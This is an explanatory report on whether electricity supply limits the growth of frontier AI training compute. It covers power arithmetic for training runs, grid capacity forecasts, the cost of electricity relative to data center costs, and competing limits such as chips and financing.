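# Electricity supply as a limit on frontier AI training

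## How electricity becomes training compute

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. During a run, specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs) perform simple arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Each of these is called a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number is the run's training compute. The largest run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that this run used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Later models may well have used more, but their developers have published too little to confirm it.

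*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI company Anthropic. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

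Some analysts think electricity is the binding limit on AI's growth, others think shortages delay data centers without stopping them, and others think the forecasts of demand are too high. They often quote figures that look alike but measure different things, so this section starts by explaining the units.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. One watt is one joule of energy per second. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one watt for an hour uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million US homes.

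Even a very large training run uses a modest amount of total energy. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), reports that all US data centers used 176,000 gigawatt-hours in 2023. The Grok 4 run equals less than 0.2% of that.

Training also requires a lot of power at a single site. Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis where Grok 4 trained, had a peak capacity of around 150 MW with its first 100,000 GPUs, and EPRI notes that the cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. To supply a load like that, a utility needs enough generation, wires and transformers to deliver that much power to the site continuously for months. It can't use surplus electricity from another state or another season.

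The need for one place comes from the way training works. Thousands of GPUs perform the same computation on different data in lockstep, as Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, describe, and they must keep exchanging results to stay in step. That is easiest when they sit close together. (Developers can split a run across sites, at a cost in engineering and fiber-optic cable.)

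Training needs a constant power supply mostly for financial reasons. A developer can save a run's progress and resume it after an interruption. But a gigawatt of servers holds about $30 billion of computing hardware, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that hardware loses value even when it is idle. Electricity is much cheaper. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the electricity to train Grok 4 cost $25 million to $62 million, out of an estimated total of $490 million. Developers will therefore pay a great deal for continuous power but very little for intermittent power. Batteries help only a little because current systems run down after a few hours.

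### Where a site's power goes

Electricity reaches a data center at thousands of volts, but the chips run on less than one. Song and colleagues describe the steps in between. Transformers lower the voltage, battery-backed units cover interruptions, and power supplies in each server rack convert alternating current to direct current, conventionally at 48 volts. Regulators beside the chip then lower the voltage to the level it needs. Each conversion loses some energy as heat. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage also requires more current. A rack that draws one megawatt at 48 volts carries about 20,000 amperes, which is why the industry is moving to 800 volts inside the rack.

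Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and removing that heat takes more electricity. Epoch AI calculated how a site's power is divided at peak operation, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 system and surveys of large data centers. Servers draw 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them. Including the other computing equipment multiplies that by 1.14, and including cooling and electrical losses multiplies the result by 1.4. The whole site therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, which account for about 40% of the total.

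| Use | Watts per 1,000 watts of GPU | Share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,000 | 41% |
| Rest of the server (ordinary processors, storage, links between chips) | 530 | 22% |
| Network switches and management machines | 210 | 9% |
| Cooling, conversion losses, lighting | 700 | 29% |

The first three rows add up to the IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment alone. All four add up to the facility power, which the grid or an on-site plant has to supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power.

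The 40% figure is an estimate from design documents, and real sites vary. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, gives a range of 50% to 60% for the largest cloud companies' data centers. Most of the difference comes from cooling efficiency and from whether one measures at peak load or over a year. Google, for example, claims an average PUE of 1.1, and using 1.1 instead of 1.4 in Epoch's calculation raises the GPU share to 52%.

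Confusing IT power with facility power causes larger errors. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, but did not specify which kind of power it meant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) interprets the figure as IT power, with 90% confidence. If that is right, and the PUE is between 1.2 and 1.4, the sites need 2.3 to 2.7 GW in total. The difference of 400 to 800 MW is several times the capacity of the original Colossus.

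### From watts to FLOP

Two simple relations connect a power supply to a training run. The energy a run uses is its average power multiplied by its duration. The compute it gets from that energy is the energy multiplied by the number of FLOP the facility achieves per joule. Putting them together and solving for power gives:

average power = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per joule × duration in seconds)

The relevant FLOP per joule is what the whole facility achieves in practice. A figure calculated from a chip's data sheet is too high because it leaves out the power used by the rest of the site and is based on the chip running at full speed all the time. GPUs spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. The fraction of the theoretical maximum that a run achieves is called its utilization, which EPRI puts at 30–40% for most large runs.

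Take a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4, with these assumptions:

- The chip is Nvidia's H100, with a peak of 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format.
- Utilization is 35%.
- Each chip has a rating of 700 watts. Using Epoch AI's overheads for Grok 4 (2.03 for other computing equipment, 1.2 for the building), that becomes about 1,705 watts of facility power at full load. Average draw during training is around three-quarters of peak, or 1,280 watts.
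- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

Each chip then delivers 3.46×10^14 FLOP per second, and dividing by 1,280 watts gives 2.7×10^11 FLOP per joule. So:

5×10^26 ÷ (2.7×10^11 × 8.64×10^6) ≈ 214 million watts

The run needs about 167,000 chips and an average of 214 MW. Over 100 days that adds up to roughly 510 gigawatt-hours.

Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is 310 gigawatt-hours, which is 40% lower. The overheads are the same, so the whole gap comes from utilization. Epoch started from an estimate that the run took 246 million H100-hours. For a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, that implies each chip averaged 5.6×10^14 FLOP per second, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. That would be remarkably high, especially if much of the run was reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Utilization is usually lower in that kind of training. But the H100 can work about twice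 as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, and the same speed is 29% of that peak, which is ordinary. Either xAI did much of the training in 8-bit, or the estimate of FLOP or of H100-hours is off. Epoch warns that xAI's statements are vague and the uncertainty is significant. A range of 300 to 500 gigawatt-hours seems reasonable.

Duration matters just as much for the power supply, and the energy figure doesn't show it. At 100 days, 246 million chip-hours means about 102,500 chips and an average of 130 MW, which fits the original Colossus well. But xAI had doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs by the spring of 2025, and EPRI notes that it isn't clear how many were online for Grok 4. With all 200,000, the same run would have taken 51 days and averaged about 250 MW, nearly doubling the demand on the grid while using the same energy. In both cases the site needs a grid connection sized for its peak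 draw, which is about a third higher than the average.

Developers have also lengthened training runs, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Because runs are longer and chips do around 40% more computation per joule each year, the power used for training has only doubled annually while compute has grown four- or fivefold.

EPRI cautions that changing one term of the equation may change others. A more efficient chip lowers the power a given run needs, but a developer may instead use it to train a larger model at the old power level. The equation holds in both cases, so it does not predict which will happen.

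### Training shares its power

The calculation above covers a final training run, the one that produces the model a company releases. Companies use most of their chips for other things, such as running experiments, generating artificial training data and training models they never release. They also run finished models to answer users, which is called inference.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared reported spending on research and development with the estimated cost of training each released model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which final training runs made up 9.6%. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed such spending. The sample is small, the error bars are wide, and spending is only a rough guide to electricity use. Still,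 final runs were a small part of the total at all three companies, which differ a lot in size and business.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for R&D and half for inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

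Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of that, counted as IT power. Allotting half of OpenAI's power to R&D gives 0.95 GW, and allotting a tenth of that to final training runs gives a little under 0.1 GW, averaged over a year. This estimate is crude because it applies a 2024 share to a fleet from the end of 2025. It also spreads the work evenly over the year, when training really happens in bursts. If the same work all fell into one 100-day run, that run would draw about 0.35 GW, which is still only around 1% of the original 30 GW.

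A country's total AI power does not show how much of it goes to training. A country could add tens of gigawatts and use nearly all of it for inference, while one short of power could still host the world's largest training run if a company there chose to cut back experiments or turn away users. The same is true of a single data center, because its owner can divide it among many jobs and customers. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, where it had trained Grok 4, to its competitor Anthropic.

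### What "a ceiling" could mean

People who argue about whether electricity will be a ceiling on AI often have different outcomes in mind. There are three.

Training compute can keep growing even if the power used for training does not. If the largest run never drew more than 1 GW, more efficient chips would still raise the compute available from that gigawatt. Growth would stop only if the efficiency gains also ended or the power available for training shrank.

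If power stopped growing, training compute could still grow, but more slowly. With runs of fixed length and chips that improve by 40% a year, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years, compared with around 17 months at the recent pace of about fivefold a year. Some slowdown is close to certain whatever happens to electricity. EPRI expects one by the 2030s unless the economy is drastically transformed, and Epoch AI argues that spending on chips cannot keep growing fast enough for many more years. Showing that electricity is the limit therefore requires showing that it will run short before funding for chips does.

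If electricity runs short at one site or in one country's grid, developers might link several data centers or build abroad. The largest training runs would then keep growing despite the local limit.

Whether electricity supply stops, slows or relocates the growth of training compute matters for arguments about dangerous AI, many of which assume continued scaling. Models have improved fairly predictably with more training compute, and scenarios of rapid progress extrapolate from that trend. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, projects that the leading company will use more than 20 times as much compute for training runs as in 2024. If electricity stopped that growth, such a scenario would need another source of progress, such as better algorithms. If it slowed the growth, the dangers would arrive later but remain. If the growth moved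 abroad, the dates might hardly change, but a different government would have authority over the data centers.

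## The view that electricity is the binding limit

Many people who study, finance or build data centers think that electricity is now the binding limit on how fast AI computing can grow. This means that more electricity would allow faster growth, while more of any other resource would change little. If they are right, developers could get enough chips to use another gigawatt of power, but extra chips would sit idle without more power.

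The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has published two papers that defend this view. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint on expanded U.S. computational capacity". In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, Maryam Khan Cope goes further and calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress".

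Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) collects similar statements from three company leaders. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expects power to limit "every data center in the future". Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would train on larger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it". Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that energy supply will limit how abundant AI can become. All three have some interest in saying so. Nvidia's newest chips do more work per watt than its old ones, so a customer short of power has a reason to upgrade, and Meta and OpenAI would like governments to approve power plants faster. Zuckerberg's remark is the most informative because it describes a choice his own company faces.

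The CSIS paper on the supply bottleneck adds that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. This would nearly prove that electricity is the binding limit if the stock of idle chips were large and growing, but a small stock would prove much less, since any company that buys hundreds of thousands of chips will have some waiting for a building. The companies also keep buying chips. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, expects the five largest cloud companies to make $745 billion to $775 billion of capital investments in 2026, which would be unlikely if they expected most of the new chips to sit unused.

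### Why supply falls behind

The argument starts with growing demand for power. Cope explains that for decades smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip without making it hotter. This trend, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to cause leakage and errors. Chips are still becoming more efficient, but demand for computing is growing faster than efficiency, so total power use is rising. S&P Global (2026) reports that grid power supplied to the largest cloud companies' data centers, leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the US rose 25% in 2025, to about 64.4 GW. Its analysts forecast 183.2 GW for 2030, up from the 117.1 GW they forecast in June 2025.

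The grid grows much more slowly. US electricity use has barely risen since 2007, so utilities have had little reason to build. The CSIS bottleneck paper reports that US generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, which is about 1% a year.

Even that overstates the growth, because much of the new capacity is wind and solar. Grid planners count a plant's effective capacity, the part of its rated output that they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, credits nuclear plants with 95% of their rating, coal with 84%, gas with 78%, onshore wind with 34% and solar with 13%. At those rates, replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that effective capacity has been flat since 2010 and may have fallen. CSIS admits the method is rough, because every grid has its own percentages. Still,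 the record 30 GW of solar that the US built in 2024 would count as only about 4 GW of effective capacity at PJM's rate, while data centers added around 13 GW of demand the following year, by S&P Global's count.

New power plants must also make up for old ones that close before they can supply new customers. CSIS therefore expects that delaying the closure of coal plants will help data centers for some years, but that the problem will return in the 2030s when those plants wear out.

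CSIS concludes that the US has effectively no spare capacity, but S&P Global finds about 70 GW of excess generating capacity nationwide, even in the most constrained hours. Both could be roughly right, since a surplus in one region does little for a data center in another. In PJM's territory, which includes the world's largest cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia, the shortage looks severe. Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* reports that utilities there had promised to serve 78 GW of large new loads by April 2026, while the plants in development would provide only 36 GW of effective capacity.

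Location matters so much because a training cluster needs an enormous amount of power at one point. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW. A grid can absorb a lot of growth when it is spread over thousands of houses and shops across a state. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin says that large campuses grow faster than local grid upgrades or government approvals. He sees the problem as local bottlenecks rather than an absolute shortage of electricity.

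Finally, money does little to speed up the building of plants and power lines. A buyer can't get a gas turbine sooner by paying more if the factory has already sold its output for years ahead. CSIS reported in 2025 that manufacturers' order books stretched past 2028, so a plant that ordered turbines that year would probably not run until 2030 or later. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. A data center takes one or two years to build, by Rabobank's figures, and a grid connection takes three to seven.

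Developers therefore care most about speed to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity there. CSIS gives the example of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the company rented gas generators small enough to arrive by road instead of waiting for the grid, at a much higher cost per unit of electricity. This shows how badly xAI wanted power, but also that it could avoid the queue by paying more. Those who think shortages only delay the buildout emphasize the second point.

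### The Howden analysis

In November 2026, the press most often quoted figures from the insurance broker Howden. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports Howden's finding that power to data centers has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by 2%. Lisay (2026), in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*, reports that Howden also found that power constraints add up to 72 months to data center construction time.

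Data centers used about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. Howden calculated that if their share stayed the same until 2030 while they grew at current rates, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from outside the grid. Howden thinks this scenario is unlikely.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that demand keeps growing at its recent pace. If 110 GW is 58% of the total, data centers would need about 190 GW in 2030, with the grid supplying the other 80 GW. Howden's total is close to S&P Global's forecast, though both could be wrong.

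The fixed 5% share is much harder to defend. If data centers took 10% of grid capacity, they would get 160 GW from the grid and need only 30 GW from elsewhere. Howden's growth rates imply that the share rose almost fiftyfold between 2000 and 2025, and it's not clear why it should stop rising now. S&P Global's 183 GW is a forecast of demand on the grid itself. But if CSIS is right that there is little spare capacity, data centers can take 10% only if someone builds new plants or other customers use less.

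Howden also assumes that the grid keeps growing at 2% a year. That was the average over a period when demand was mostly flat, so it is a poor guide to how fast the US could build if it had to. Developers built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. But the industry has lost some of its ability to build. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told *Fortune* that utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure".

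Comparing percentages also makes the present gap look wider than it is. Two percent of 1,318 GW is 26 GW, twice what data centers added in 2025. If data centers follow S&P Global's forecast, their yearly additions will overtake those of a grid growing at 2% in about 2029. New supply would fall behind sooner if most of the new capacity is solar. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* misstated Howden's comparison of growth rates as a claim that demand is ten times supply, which would mean that nine-tenths of the country's data center demand is going unmet.

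### What Anthropic told the government

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) set out what the company wanted the US executive branch to do about power. Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of American companies doing the same, frontier training alone would need 20 to 25 GW.

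Anthropic based the 50 GW on outside forecasts, which don't all measure the same thing. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, projected 117 GW for AI worldwide in 2028, and the US accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW of IT power for AI in the US, which would be 67 to 78 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated 74 to 132 GW for US data centers of every kind. Compared with these forecasts, 50 GW is conservative. But RAND extrapolated from the production of AI chips, so its figure is what AI would use if enough power were available.

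Anthropic warned that a lack of infrastructure might start to limit AI significantly in the US by 2028. It noted that China had added over 400 GW to its grid in the previous year, compared with several dozen GW in the US. It asked the government to lease federal land for data centers, speed up environmental reviews, help build transmission lines and offer loans to makers of turbines and grid equipment. It also suggested that the government could require utilities to connect projects critical to national security.

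Anthropic would benefit from nearly everything it requests, and a higher estimate of need makes the requests more persuasive. A company asking for help also needs the problem to look both serious and solvable. Anthropic presents it that way, and explicitly rejects the idea that the US can't build enough in its report. These incentives don't make the estimate wrong. RAND and the Berkeley laboratory, which had no data centers to power, produced figures at least as high.

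### Building less, or stalling

"Power is the limit" can mean either the weak claim that companies would build more data centers if they could get more power, or the strong claim that power will become so scarce that AI capability stalls.

Good evidence supports the weak claim, and most who hold this view claim nothing stronger. Zuckerberg states it almost word for word. In their remarks, Huang and Altman talk about the amount of computing or AI, and neither predicts that models will stop improving. The CSIS bottleneck paper predicts continued growth and cites data showing that over 80 GW of US data center capacity could come online by 2030. Anthropic worries that the US will fall behind or that companies will build abroad.

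Industry reports also fit the weak claim. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid constraints are holding up projects in the US and Europe, and that developers have responded by planning their own gas plants. SemiAnalysis reports that many leading developers plan sites of 5 GW or more in Texas with on-site power. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told *Fortune* that she expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss developers' one-to-two-year timelines. Such delays would be widespread, but delayed data centers still get built. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that electricity production and distribution are so far keeping up with AI data centers, though barely.

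The claim that a lack of power could halt the AI boom appears mostly in headlines. TechRadar warned that the boom could come to "a grinding halt by 2030". In *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, Amir (2026) covers a report by the research firm Gartner, but the finding he describes is milder than his headline. It is that access to power, instead of chips, might be the bottleneck by 2030.

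ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, comes closer to the strong claim. Cope quotes the company's 2024 message to investors, which said that "energy use could set a ceiling on training capability". ASML was describing what could happen if the industry fails to deal with cost and power use, and it sees its own machines as part of the remedy.

Cope's position is harder to pin down because she states Watt's Law in two ways. In her summary, she writes that AI capability scales with the *growth* of available power, multiplied by innovation across the whole system. Read literally, that means capability stalls as soon as power stops growing, because the product is then zero. Later she writes that capability scales with available power multiplied by efficiency, which allows progress on a fixed power supply as long as efficiency improves. The second version fits the physics of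 training, but it supports only the weak claim. Cope also writes that power limits how quickly companies can deploy new computing, and that markets can ease the constraints over time, but she fears that rival countries won't wait.

The strong claim needs much more than a shortage on the US grid. All of the following would have to be true:

- Power for AI stops growing nearly everywhere that developers could build, including at sites with their own power plants and in other countries.
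- Chips and software stop getting more computation out of each joule, after recent gains of about 40% a year.
- Developers can't or won't move power from other uses to training. If the world's AI chips were stuck at 30 GW, a run that drew 0.35 GW could still grow tenfold and take only 12% of the total, at the expense of experiments or paying customers.
- Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, also slows to almost nothing.
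- Power runs out before something else does. Money for chips might run short first. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that energy is "necessary but not sufficient" for better AI, and a stall caused by a lack of good data or new ideas would look much the same from outside.

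## The view that electricity delays the buildout without stopping it

Other researchers expect developers to find the power despite these shortages. Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued this in a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* *AI energy use*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, summarizes their position by saying that power "is less of a bottleneck than you think". In the institute's July 2026 overview, Ostrovsky explains the reasoning and concludes that US electricity production will "probably" keep up with data centers.

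Proponents of this view accept that power is scarce. Ostrovsky writes that a lack of grid connections has held AI companies back and pushed them into generating power on site. Proponents disagree with CSIS and Cope about how much the shortage reduces growth.

A delay doesn't necessarily lower the growth rate. Suppose developers want to double their power every year. If every site opens a year late, they always have half the power they wanted, but it still doubles every year. If the wait gets three months longer each year, their power grows only 1.7-fold a year, and if it gets a full year longer each year, growth stops. So the view can be right even if waits are long, as long as they don't keep getting longer.

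So far the largest sites show no sign of delay. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. It also estimates that OpenAI's total capacity tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and roughly tripled again, to 1.9 GW, during 2025. But some of these sites may have secured their power before the recent rush, in which case longer waits would show up only later. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that capacity for the most ambitious projects is coming online much more slowly than it was announced. OpenAI's Stargate program plans more than 9 GW in the US by 2029 and had 0.3 GW running by April 2026.

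### What electricity adds to the cost

The economic argument starts from the fact that electricity costs little compared with everything else in a data center. Epoch AI modelled a typical site with 1 GW of IT power, owned by a large US cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year. Most of that is the cost of the servers and buildings, including the cost of capital, spread over their useful lives.

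The model's assumptions also give the electricity bill. The site has a PUE of 1.14, draws 71% of its capacity on average, and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

Electricity is therefore about 7% of the yearly cost. The table shows what happens if its price rises and nothing else changes.

| Price of electricity | Yearly electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Rise in total |
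|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 cents per kWh | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | none |
| 16.7 cents (doubled) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| 33.4 cents (four times) | $2.37 billion | $10.3 billion | 21% |
| 83.4 cents (ten times) | $5.91 billion | $13.8 billion | 63% |

Other assumptions make electricity a larger share of the total cost, but not by enough to change the argument. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that electricity for a gigawatt-scale site costs $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. With that figure, electricity is 14% of the total in Epoch AI's model, so doubling the price again would add 14% to the total. The model assumes that the site buys all its power from the grid, and power from an on-site plant would probably cost more.

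The lifetime of the chips affects Epoch AI's total far more than the price of power does. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference ten times the size of the electricity bill.

These figures also explain why developers pay so much for speed. Without electricity, the site still costs $7.9 billion a year, or about $660 million a month. Leaving a finished, fully equipped data center idle for one month therefore costs more than a year of electricity. A developer who paid double for power for five years in order to start a year sooner would spend an extra $3 billion and avoid $7.9 billion of idle costs. (A developer that hasn't yet bought the chips avoids most of those costs, but it loses a year of revenue instead.)

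### From paying more to getting more

Ostrovsky infers that operators who are prepared to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power, and that supply will rise to meet their demand. That requires high prices to lead someone to build. Works in Progress explains how electricity markets do this: every plant running at a given time receives the price needed to run the most expensive one, so a shortage raises profits for all of them and attracts builders.

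This mechanism has worked in Texas, where the highest solar output on the main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. As solar grew, the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the day's highest price to 39%, which gave developers a reason to build sources that supply power at other hours. A data center can also bypass the market, as xAI did when it used gas turbines to open a 140 MW site in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects solar power to help too, along with data centers that agree to use less power at peak times.

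However, when turbine factories are sold out for years, a higher price can't bring new equipment at once and only changes who gets the turbines available. *Out of Thin Air*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes transformers and transmission lines as "badly supply constrained" too, and says this is unlikely to be fully fixed in the next few years.

That might still be enough for AI. Data centers that run AI use only a few percent of US electricity, so their owners could outbid other buyers for much of the new equipment even if the total did not grow much. Other buyers would then go short or pay more, which the public might not accept.

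Developers can't buy everything they need, whatever price they offer. Mytton points out in *AI's power problem* that grid operators must keep the supply reliable for existing customers, so they are cautious about changing the network, while data center companies want to move quickly. The National Center for Energy Analytics thinks the US is technically able to produce the extra gas and build the pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. If so, developers' willingness to pay will help only where it persuades regulators and utilities to act faster.

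Electricity's share of costs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows how much more a buyer could afford to pay but not how much power is available. A substation costs little compared with the servers it feeds, but a site without one can't use the grid. This objection is strong for the next few years but weakens over a decade, since manufacturers with full order books have time to build factories and governments have time to change their rules.

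### What flat generation shows

People who doubt that the US can build enough often point out that its electricity generation has hardly grown for decades. Ostrovsky reads this as a sign that nobody needed more. If demand had exceeded supply, prices would have risen. Instead, the inflation-adjusted average price stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2000 to 2024.

This is probably right about the past, and if so, the US did not spend two decades trying and failing to expand its supply. But those years don't show how fast supply would respond to a jump in demand, because there wasn't one. According to Ostrovsky, demand hasn't grown at the rate now forecast since the 1980s. The gas boom of 2001 to 2005 is better evidence that the country can build quickly, though the industry had more recent experience of building then.

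Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. If flat prices were a sign of slack demand, this increase suggests that demand is beginning to outrun supply there. But some observers blame the increase on flawed forecasts by the regional grid operator, and prices in Texas, which also has many new data centers, rose only in line with the national average.

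### How much power has to be found

Whether supply can keep up depends on how much electricity AI will need, and Epoch AI's estimates have risen. In November 2025, *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that US AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. It put 30 GW at about 5% of average US generation and 2.5% of China's, and called these fractions "large but manageable". Ostrovsky's overview, published eight months later, says that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. All of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025. An additional 100 GW would equal nearly a fifth of current US generation, which is much harder to call manageable.

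A more modest claim, about training alone, has broader support. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW if current growth continues. They judge that the power plants and links between data centers now under construction in the US are probably enough to support runs of around 10 GW, so energy will "likely not prevent compute scaling" before the end of the decade.

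This is easier to defend than Ostrovsky's claim, because a country could find 10 GW for one run and still be short of power for everything else. But it comes from a synthesis of existing research, which adds expert scrutiny rather than new measurements of the grid. Ten gigawatts also falls short of the upper end of the range, and reaching it may depend on training one model across several sites. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues list whether energy production can keep pace with AI as a gap in the evidence, and they include energy bottlenecks among the reasons progress could slow or plateau by 2030. They also cite a survey whose median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity at the end of 2030. At today's level of generation, that is less than half of Ostrovsky's 100 GW, so far less power would have to be found if the forecast is right.

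### Chips, memory and money

If chips or money run out before electricity does, more electricity would not make AI computing grow faster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, even though the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need is also in short supply, and SK Hynix, a leading maker, had sold its entire 2026 output in advance.

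A queue for chips, like the cloud companies' continued spending, suggests that power isn't the only tight limit, though buyers might also be hoarding. The price of renting chips is less informative because a rented chip comes with a building and electricity, so the price would rise whether chips or powered sites were scarce. By May 2026 it had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2.

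Chips look less restrictive over a longer period. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, but Bengio and colleagues report estimates that chip production could support a training run in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At the current rate of growth, a training run that year would need only 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. Both figures assume that investment continues.

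Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests that assumption on Anthropic. In November 2025, when the company's revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in US data centers. By August 2026, investors had committed nearly $50 billion in debt to the buildout:

- $34.5 billion pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. The chip company Broadcom, which benefits from the deployment, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying.
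- About $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity for computing equipment. Google gives similar support there if the company renting the sites, Fluidstack, stops paying.

Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion of the chip debt without such backing, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the backed debt. Much of this financing was arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

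One company with exceptional growth and rich suppliers may not be typical. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from three smaller cloud companies described capital as the main bottleneck for AI. Those companies have less to offer a lender than Google or Broadcom, but even the largest companies are under financial strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

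The Anthropic study also contains some evidence for the other side. It treats sites with a large power connection, finished grid studies and permits as scarce, and explains that Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers so that they wouldn't have to wait for one company to prepare every site. In 2026, money seems to limit the leading AI developers less than chips or powered sites do. It is hard to tell which of those two limits them more, and the answer probably differs from company to company.

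### How the view could be wrong

Ostrovsky acknowledges that utilities may fail to keep up with demand, which could cause power shortages. The remedies have known weaknesses. Solar power is intermittent, and if data centers could easily cut their use at peak times, they would already be doing so.

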